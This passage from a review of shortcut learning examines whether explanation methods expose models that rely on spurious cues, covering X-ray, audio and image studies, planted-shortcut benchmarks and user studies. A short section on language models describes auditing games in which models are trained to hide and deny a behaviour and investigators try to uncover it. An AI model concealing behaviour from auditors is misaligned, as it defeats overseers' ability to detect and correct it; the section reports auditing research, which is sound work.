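In the hospital cases that people often cite alongside the horse, researchers mostly found the failure before they had an explanation of it. Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia network on a third hospital system and found that it generalised badly. They also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two systems that supplied the training data. Pneumonia was present in about 34% of the images from one of these systems and about 1% from the other, so the hospital system was a strong cue for pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital system alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test data, where guessing would score 0.5.

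The heat maps from this work have bright spots on the metal markers that radiographers place in the corner of an X-ray. These heat maps explain the network that identifies which hospital an X-ray came from, so they show that the markers reveal the hospital. They don't show whether the pneumonia network used the markers.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a shortcut in their network by changing the mix of test patients. The network scored 0.78 at detecting fractures on an ordinary test set. When they chose patients so that personal traits such as age were no longer correlated with fractures, the score fell to 0.67. When they also balanced hospital variables, such as the scanner model and whether the order was urgent, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The method needed no data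 from an outside hospital to expose these cues, but it only works for cues that someone has recorded.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) tested networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The networks scored above 0.99 on X-rays from the sources that supplied the training data but below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. This drop exposed the failure, and heat maps suggested a cause by highlighting text markers and the edges of the images. The experimenters then checked the markers by swapping them between images, which changed the networks' output.

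### One base model, many uses

Each of those networks did one job, but engineers now often start from a base model, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of data without task-specific labels. The base model turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and the engineers train only a small classifier on top. Any classifier built this way can inherit a shortcut from the base model. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in several base models.

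The medical example imitates the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few images of the disease existed. Its dataset combined 2,597 older X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 images from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed the disease. Every positive image therefore came from GitHub. The base model was PubMedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and their captions. A classifier on top of it reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It classified all the NIH test images correctly but wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 GitHub images without COVID-19 as positive. A rule based only on an image's source, with every GitHub image labelled as COVID-19, would have scored 82.1% on the same test.

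To see what the classifier might have inherited, Kauffmann and colleagues explained PubMedCLIP itself. A base model makes no diagnosis, so they explained why it treats two images as similar. The similarity is the dot product of the representations $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$, and a method called BiLRP divides it among pairs of image regions, one from each picture:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

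For each number $k$ in the representation, relevance propagation (LRP) assigns every region of each image a share of that number. The product $\otimes$ multiplies every share in one image by every share in the other. In two example pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came from text printed on both images.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that this reliance on text explains the false alarms. This is plausible, but their main results do not include a test with the text painted out. Anyone who knew which source each image came from could also have found the problem by comparing accuracy on the two sources. BiLRP did not need to know the source, or even have a diagnostic task, which would matter to a company that supplies a base model without knowing what its customers will build.

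For photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues tested the explanation on changed images. In CLIP, a general-purpose base model, BiLRP attributed the similarity between two images of garbage trucks to a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every test image, so that it no longer helped to distinguish eight kinds of truck, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For two other base models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, BiLRP had attributed the similarity to the truck itself, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The explanations had therefore correctly indicated which of the three models the change would affect.

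The results for 16 kinds of fish are less clear. BiLRP showed all three models responding to the people in the pictures rather than the fish. On a rebalanced set of images that all contained people, Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% and SimCLR from 82.2% to 78.6%. But CLIP lost only 2.7 points, and an ordinary network trained with labels lost 2.0, so most of CLIP's loss may be because these images are harder. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the larger drops to how SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match different crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle tends to appear in both crops, so the models can match the crops using the person alone. If this is right, collecting more photographs of the same kind would not remove the shortcut.

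Their factory example is the most convincing, because the explanation pointed to a weakness that nobody would have guessed from looking at the pictures. D2Neighbors is a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares a photograph $x$ with photographs $u_j$ of flawless products:

$$f(x)=\operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2$$

The soft minimum is roughly the distance to the nearest flawless examples, and a large value means a likely defect. On five products where the detector worked well, its average F1 score was 0.92. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1.

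To explain these scores, Kauffmann and colleagues converted each image into frequencies and back before it reached the detector. This leaves the output unchanged but lets relevance propagation divide the score among coarse and fine patterns as well as pixels. Much of the score came from the defects, as it should, but a good part came from very fine detail in the background. Smoothing an image should therefore lower its score and make the detector miss defects. They replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with a better one, which smooths the edges between pixels. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 of PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. The factory was simulated, but a real one could easily make the same change during a software update.

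Kauffmann and colleagues present their work as the first to show that such shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already done much of this for defect detectors. It compares explanations with hand-drawn outlines of the true defects and reports shortcuts in every model it examines, though the shortcuts differed between models. Combining the models reduced the problem.

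### Diagnosis from silence

Researchers can also find a shortcut without an explanation of the model. They have trained classifiers to recognise depression, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria (speech problems caused by poor muscle control) from voice recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) used software to remove the speech from five collections of such recordings and trained classifiers on what was left. The table gives weighted F1 scores for one of their three ways of turning sound into numbers, a network called wav2vec 2.0.

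| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma used only the silence in recordings from the UCLASS collection to predict where each one was made. They did not predict a diagnosis because everyone in the collection stutters. If a clinic records the patients and a university records the healthy volunteers, a classifier could tell the two groups apart by the room instead of the voice.

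The other rows need more caution. TORGO has only 15 speakers, and a fifth of them are set aside for testing, so its scores rest on about three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants are not depressed, so a classifier that always answers "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66. With one of the other sets of sound features, the classifier scored 0.66 to 0.67 on both the full recordings and the silences, so it may have learned nothing from either rather than used a shortcut. The silences may also contain signs of symptoms, since the software could leave in breathing or the unvoiced parts of words.

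Jouaiti and Ma used an explanation method only afterwards, and only on TORGO. Features related to loudness, which might reflect the distance to the microphone, had the highest Shapley values. After all the recordings were adjusted to the same overall loudness, the classifier scored 0.83 on full recordings (0.82 before) and 0.92 on silence (0.90 before), and other features had the highest Shapley values. Loudness was therefore at most one of several cues the classifier could use, and correcting for it, as the first explanation suggested, did not solve the problem. The audit includes no recordings from outside the five collections, so it does not measure how much worse a diagnostic system would perform in a new clinic.

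### Repairing a model once the cue is known

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired three of their models without retraining them. In CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original images stayed about the same. For D2Neighbors and PatchCore, they blurred every image before passing it to the detector. Under the new shrinking program, this raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and from 0.85 to 0.96 for PatchCore. Repairing a base model in this way can help every classifier built on it.

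Average accuracy can hide the people or images that a shortcut harms most, so Delzer and Bender also report the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images, split by the correct answer and the value of the misleading cue. They compare five repair methods on small image collections. In the first four rows of the table below, the cue agrees with the answer in 98% of the training images, so each group where it misleads has only 8 of the 800 training images. The last row uses a real collection with its natural mix of cases.

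DFR retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors. P-ClArC estimates the direction that represents the cue inside the network, much as TCAV does for a concept, and removes it. RR-ClArC uses the same kind of direction but retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to it. CFKD adds artificial counterexamples to the training data.

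| Task (misleading cue) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling face (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital's colouring) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
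| Ovarian follicle stage (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Most repairs helped, some greatly, but no method was best on every task. For smiling faces, the best accuracy on the worst-served group was still close to chance. In another version of the cancer task, where the cue misled in only one group, CFKD lowered the worst accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Engineers would also struggle to choose among the methods. In the artificial collections, the tuning data for each method had only two images in each group where the cue misled, and Delzer and Bender call the resulting choices unreliable.

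CFKD, short for counterfactual knowledge distillation, combines explanation and repair. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, applied it to the follicle collection, which comes from tests of whether chemicals harm rats' ovaries. The classifier must tell primordial follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells inside them. Growing follicles are usually larger, and a rule based on size alone would be right for 82% of the 1,507 images. The explanation showed that the classifier used size, a cue Bender and colleagues had already noticed in a preliminary analysis of the data.

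An image generator altered each picture slightly until the classifier changed its answer. It might, for example, shrink a growing follicle without changing the cells inside. If the classifier then labelled the follicle "primordial", a teacher who knew the biology would object that it was still growing. The altered picture would go into the training data with the correct label, as an example of the rare small growing follicles, and the classifier would train again. After that, the generator had to change the inner cells to change the classifier's answer.

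The method depends on both the generator and the teacher. On the cancer images, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with Bender and colleagues' preferred generator, but three others produced no gain. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network that had learned from data without the shortcut. An engineer with a real problem would not have such a network. A human teacher also worked, but only on the squares and with a weaker shortcut. The 2026 comparison does not provide independent support, because two of CFKD's developers wrote it and its average accuracies for CFKD on the five tasks in the table are identical to those from 2025.

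The other four methods need labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender used the true labels for the results in the table. When they tried to get the labels with SpRAy instead, they could not get usable ones for four of the nine versions of their collections, even though they knew what they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. For the faces that were not smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC raised the worst accuracy on that task to only 12.6%, compared with 32.6% with the true labels.

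Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have revealed a second shortcut. It grouped the cancer images by a black bar across part of the image, which by chance appeared in only one class. It often grouped the hair images by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not pursue them.

### The searches that nobody publishes

Teams that look through a thousand heat maps and find nothing odd seldom publish the result, whether the model is sound or the search missed a fault. The published cases are therefore mostly successful searches, and they don't show how likely the next search is to find a shortcut. Ten successes could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. Delzer and Bender are unusual in reporting how often SpRAy failed, but they chose the tasks and already knew the cues.

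*Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* notes that researchers have often identified these faults only in retrospect. Its example is a group of networks that predicted how strongly a drug candidate binds to a protein, and seemed to do so by learning how the two interact. Control calculations and explanations later showed that the networks had largely memorised the drug molecules, which can yield accurate predictions because similar molecules often bind with similar strength. By then, other researchers had already published the predictions and drawn conclusions from them.

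The cues in the famous cases are probably not typical either. Snow, copyright tags and printed text each occupy a specific part of the image, which a heat map can highlight. Bender and colleagues point out that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to size or colour, and cannot highlight something that is absent. For instance, a model might treat the lack of a hospital marker as a sign of health, and its heat map would have nothing to mark. False alarms also go unreported, because a team that finds a suspicious bright patch and then learns that it is harmless has little to publish. To estimate how often explanations find shortcuts and how often they raise false alarms, experimenters need some models with known shortcuts and some with none.

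## Can explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Researchers can obtain such models by planting the shortcut themselves. They add a cue to the training data, check which of the trained networks rely on it, and then score each explanation as right or wrong. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested feature attribution, concept activation and training point ranking this way. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag, and they ask whether she would discover this from an explanation.

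### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

The networks in the experiment sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone growth, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each collection, Adebayo and colleagues linked one class to a cue. The cue was a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In one version, the tag appeared on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

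A network could still ignore a planted cue, so they measured each network's reliance on it. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the linked class $j$, added the cue, and counted how many moved to that class:

$$s=\Pr\big(\hat y(x\text{ with cue})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

Networks with $s$ above 0.85 counted as reliant. Those below 0.1 for every class and all three cues counted as clean.

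A high value shows that the cue can override the rest of the image, but the network may still use other features. The two small X-ray networks $f$ and $g$ from earlier would both score 1, because adding a tag always sets off the alarm if it was off before. In $g$, however, an opacity also sets off the alarm without any tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless define the correct explanation of a network that relies on the cue as one that gives the cue all the credit. This definition may be too strict for some of their networks.

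### Heat maps with the tag in view

They tested four attribution methods. The plain gradient and integrated gradients work as described earlier. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network but drops negative signals on the way.

To compare two heat maps $a$ and $b$, they used the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look:

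$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

$\mu$ stands for average brightness, $\sigma^2$ for variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ for covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues call 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives their average scores for the tag on hand X-rays.

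| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network on tagged images, and the correct map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and the same correct map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and clean networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and clean networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

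Someone who already suspects the tag cannot reliably tell from the heat map of a tagged image whether a network relies on it. The maps of reliant networks mostly highlight the tag (first row), but so do the maps of clean networks (second row). With the dog photographs, the gradient maps of clean networks matched the "correct" map better (0.76) than those of reliant networks did (0.71).

How much should a highlighted tag worry the engineer? By Bayes' rule, it changes the odds that her network is reliant by the ratio of two detection rates:

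$$\frac{P(\text{reliant}\mid\text{mark})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{mark})}=\frac{P(\text{mark}\mid\text{reliant})}{P(\text{mark}\mid\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{reliant})}{P(\text{clean})}$$

Suppose one network in ten is reliant, and the tag lights up in 90% of reliant networks and 60% of clean ones. If the tag lights up, the probability that a network is reliant rises from 10% to only about 14%. These rates are invented, and we can't calculate the real ones from average similarities, but the second row suggests that the ratio between the two rates isn't large.

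Guided backpropagation did best on networks that relied on the shortcut, but it also raised the most false alarms on hand X-rays. Earlier researchers had found that maps of this type barely depend on the network's upper layers. Such maps mostly show what stands out in the image, which would explain both results. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) had already reported that some methods are more likely than others to give high scores to unimportant features.

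For the blurred background, the similarity to the correct map fell to between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand X-rays and never exceeded 0.35 on the other images. These figures may be unreliable, because an appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays, under another name and with no explanation of the difference. Even a perfect map would only highlight the whole background, so the engineer would still have to guess that the network responds to the blur.

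### Images without the cue

The last row of the table is the paper's test for an unknown shortcut. It simulates an engineer who has only untagged images and compares the reliant network's maps with a clean network's. If the maps look the same, they give her no sign of the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal the shortcut under these conditions.

The paper's own scale doesn't support that reading very well. For three of the four methods the similarity is 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak on that scale, so the maps of the two networks did differ. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, produced maps that were nearly alike. But the difference doesn't show that the engineer could find the shortcut, because she has no clean version of her network to compare it with. Two clean networks trained from different random seeds might also differ just as much, and none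 of the paper's measures compares such a pair. The similarity scores therefore don't settle the question, and the negative verdict on heat maps has to rest on the experiment with people.

The test also assumes that she never explains a tagged image, which is unlikely for a common shortcut. If a fifth of the hospital's images have the tag, the chance that 20 randomly chosen images all lack it is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. For a cue found in one image in a hundred, the chance is 82%, and an engineer who receives a network without its data may have no tagged images. So the situation the test simulates can occur, but for many shortcuts the harder problem is recognising the cue as a fault once an explanation highlights it.

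Concept activation produced fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method distinguished the networks that relied on it from the clean ones. This method missed the blur too. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, however, they found no significant difference between reliant and clean networks. They also tried generating concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripes and the blur.

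Training point ranking revealed the shortcut if someone explained a tagged image and noticed that the most influential training images were also tagged. Such rankings are commonly judged by the share of top examples that belong to the test image's class. This share rose in networks that relied on the tag, because all the tagged training images belonged to one class. An engineer using this measure would therefore rate a network more highly because of its shortcut.

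### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with the field. Only some participants were told about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

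| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept activation rated the model that relied on the shortcut unfavourably. Every other group gave it at least a 3. From this, the paper concludes that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown.

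That is a fair conclusion if the task is to keep a bad model out of use, since a rating of 3 would not block it. But among people who received no warning, the reliant model's median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad or concept activation and 4 without explanations. The clean model's median was 4 in all three cases. The paper marks both 3s as statistically significant. These explanations seem to have made people hesitate about the reliant model in particular, which might be enough to prompt further tests. With training point ranking, the median was 3 for both models, so it just made people warier in general.

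I wouldn't put much weight on a single point, though.

Participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the reliant model 4 and the clean one 3. This is the reverse of the correct order, so gaps of this size can arise even when participants have no insight into the model.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, warns in MIT CSAIL's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* that explanations make both experts and laypeople overconfident in a system. The medians above show no sign of this, but other experiments do show harm. In the user studies in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people watched a classifier at work and then had to predict its decisions on new images. They did worse with uninformative explanations than with none. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examined whether people notice that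 a model discriminates by race or gender when extras such as accuracy figures accompany its explanations, and found that the extras led people to support such models without justification.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Perhaps the explanations contain evidence of the shortcut, but people cannot see that evidence. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean networks on simple computer-drawn shapes. The classifier was trained on labelled explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then labelled explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

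The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, a reader who has seen no explanation is uncertain by exactly one bit. For an ideal classifier, the remaining uncertainty is

$$\ell = 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{reliant}},P_{\text{clean}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this to be a usable estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing.

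| Images | Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| dSprites | Influential examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| dSprites | Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes (solid shapes) | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3dshapes | Influential examples | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes | Concept extraction | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

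On the solid shapes, the heat maps almost always revealed that the network relied on the cue, even for images from other classes that lacked it. A person would see nothing odd in the maps for those images.

The two papers measure different things, although the subtitle of Cardozo and colleagues' paper presents this result as a refutation of Adebayo and colleagues. Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier on 140 networks whose faults were already labelled, then tested it on the same cue. An engineer who could assemble that training set would already know the shortcut. Training the classifier on squares and testing it on stripes would better match the problem of finding a shortcut she doesn't suspect. The classifier may also have detected some general trace of training on altered images rather than reliance on the shortcut. The experiment does establish that the explanations contain usable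 information, at least for simple shapes, and that the 2022 user study cannot rule out a reader who would interpret them better than its participants did.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores directly. They generated heat maps of pure noise, which scored 0.996 on the unknown-shortcut measure, against 0.991 for ideal heat maps. Their own measure gave the noise 0.512, or about chance. The criticism is hard to reconcile with the statement by Adebayo and colleagues that two random images score well below 0.1. One possible reason is that the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the formula for structural similarity dominate when the values in both maps are tiny by comparison, so any two maps score close to 1. In that case the 0.996 reflects the scaling of the noise and doesn't discredit the values of 0.35 to 0.39.

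### Forcing a network to use the cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took more care over the ground truth. In an earlier planted-shortcut dataset, the background perfectly matched the animal, but they found that a network trained on it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone. We therefore can't assume that the background is the correct explanation for the network's predictions.

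To solve this, they break the link between the original image and its label by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label. A classifier that ignores the cue can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$ the labels are random, so a network that gets 95% right on this data must be using the cue, because nothing else predicts the label.

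They applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 passed 95% accuracy. For those, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}\approx 1$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. None of the five methods managed this consistently. SHAP came out best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map that scattered its attribution at random would have scored 40%.

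The methods did worse still on images without a watermark. The network classified these as negative because the watermark was missing, but the maps seldom highlighted the empty spot where it would have been. SHAP also performed better as the watermark grew more visible, so it was least useful for faint watermarks, which an engineer would most need help to find.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in text for attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts in some language networks. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was right more than 97% of the time, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet the articles received just 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Models built to select a few words and predict from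 those alone did much better, although they sometimes selected articles that carried no information.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train another model that must use a known cue and check that their explanation method finds it. Failing this test clearly rules a method out for that kind of cue, but passing it shows only that the method can find cues somebody thought of planting.

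More recent experiments also vary the strength of the cue, because a real network may rely on a cue only partly, and the 2022 thresholds leave out everything between 0.1 and 0.85. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to anything from 0% to 100% of the dog pictures in training, in 17 steps, and then adds it to pictures of ships to test whether the network classifies them as dogs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a colour tint over the whole image, which no heat map could locate.

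### Coughs and laughter

Tests on sound are cleaner in one respect, because experimenters know exactly when a cue occurs. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to recordings of "happy" speech and trained a network to recognise emotions. Its AUC for happiness (the chance that it scores a random happy recording above a random non-happy one) rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

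To explain the network's output for a recording, Bolaños and colleagues cut the recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silenced different combinations of them, and ran the network on thousands of altered copies. A second model then learned which pieces changed the output most. Its importance scores separated the coughs from the rest of the recording with an average AUC of 0.92. Bolaños and colleagues write that this would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, but they didn't test this with any developers.

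In their example, the explanation of a network trained without added coughs also gave the cough some importance, though less than the word "great". They think this is probably accurate, because the network's training data contained few coughs and an unfamiliar noise could well affect its output. Some of the "false alarms" in the 2022 experiment may also have been accurate, because a network counted as clean even if the tag changed its output on up to 10% of images.

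A follow-up comes much closer to the engineer's problem. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, built an automatic search that nobody tells what to look for:

1. Explain 30 recordings from a class and silence all but the most important tenth of each.
2. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
3. Have a language model extract up to five recurring sounds that set the class apart from the others.
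4. Keep a sound only if at least three of the six models led to it.

The search was tested on pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. In four of five pairs the network had learned the shortcut, since its performance dropped significantly on recordings without the accompanying sound. For running water and similar sounds, which came with women's speech, recall (averaged over the target class and the rest) fell from 0.847 to 0.579.

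The search identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it returned only "continuous sound". The network had not learned the shortcut in the fifth pair, dogs and clocks, and the search correctly did not return clocks.

These results are promising, but the sample is small. Some doubt remains about what the search detects, because nearly every applause clip in the altered data contained laughter, so a description of randomly chosen moments might also have mentioned it. The result for dogs and clocks is evidence against this, but it comes from only one pair. The search also returned "explosion" and "beep" for a network trained on applause without laughter. A person would have to decide which of these terms to pursue, and the experiment had no human participants.

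The 2022 finding has partly held up. Heat maps still raise false alarms, as Clark and colleagues showed again in 2026 with watermarked images of cats and dogs. The broader claim, that post-hoc explanations cannot reveal an unsuspected shortcut, now looks too strong for cues that appear in the explained data and that a describing model can put into words. Nobody seems to have repeated the user study with these newer methods, and they would probably still miss a faint blur.

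Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray classifier that learns a typical picture for each disease. After its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts, the text was legible in the picture it learned for that disease, so nobody had to pick the right patient to explain. However, the shortcut was again a visible tag, and the approach does not help someone who receives an ordinary network.

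### Hidden behaviour in language models

For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) screens a list of candidate cues, so it can only find shortcuts that are on the list. For a cue associated with the label $k$, it takes the training texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label. It then compares how often the classifier answers $k$ on these texts with how often it does so when the cue is absent. A significantly higher rate with the cue suggests that the classifier relies on it, and the method then tests the cue with edited texts. In the earlier X-ray example, this comparison would detect the model that reads the tag, using the 5% of images where tag and diagnosis disagree.

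Larger language models require a different kind of planted test because they don't sort inputs into a few classes. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and to conceal it, then test whether an investigator can identify it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 such models and an automated investigator that can use various tools. Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that only send the model questions and collect its answers. Some tools performed well on their own but didn't improve the investigator's results. Similarly, the heat maps in the 2022 study pointed to the tag but didn't lead people to reject the model.

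A hidden behaviour differs somewhat from a shortcut, since somebody trained the model to have it and to deny it. The audit's outcome also depends heavily on the training method. In AuditBench, models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds on implanted behaviours would also succeed on ones that arise naturally. The same doubt applies to all the tags, stripes and coughs described above.

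## Can explanations made on known data predict behaviour on unseen data?

The claim that the tag reader detects pneumonia fitted the home hospital's data but failed elsewhere, and other explanations made on known data may also fail on new data. To test fairly whether an explanation has predictive value, researchers explain the model using only known data and write down what the model should do on a different kind of input. They then run the model on such input and compare the result with the prediction. Most of the experiments with planted shortcuts did not go this far and tested only whether an explanation pointed to a cue.

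### Faithful to which data?

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, split faithfulness into two measures. Their example is a classifier that names the landscape in a photograph and explains the answer "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of images with this same explanation that also get the answer "savannah". Sufficiency is the share of all images containing a zebra that get this answer, whatever explanations they receive themselves:

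$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $e(x)$ is the explanation, and $\mu$ is the distribution the other images come from. The score therefore depends on $\mu$. The explanation "contains a zebra" might score close to 1 on wildlife photographs and much lower on a collection that includes zoos.

Sufficiency is more useful than consistency for forecasting, because a person can see whether a new photograph contains a zebra without running the model. Consistency requires an explanation of the new image, which most methods have to run the model to produce. SHAP has perfect consistency, because its completeness means that two inputs with equal attributions must have equal scores, but this doesn't help anyone predict a score in advance. SHAP also doesn't specify which other inputs an explanation covers, so its sufficiency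 isn't clearly defined.

Anchors, a rule-based method, explains a model's decision with a rule, and the model should give the same answer wherever that rule applies. Dasgupta and colleagues used it on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one man, a loose rule covered 7,438 people in the test set, and the model gave 7,049 of them (95%) the same answer as him. A stricter rule covered 1,690 people, and the model gave 1,655 of them (98%) the same answer. One of the stricter rule's three conditions concerned the record's sampling weight, which is roughly the number of people it stands for in the census. There is little reason to expect a rule with such a condition to hold in another survey.

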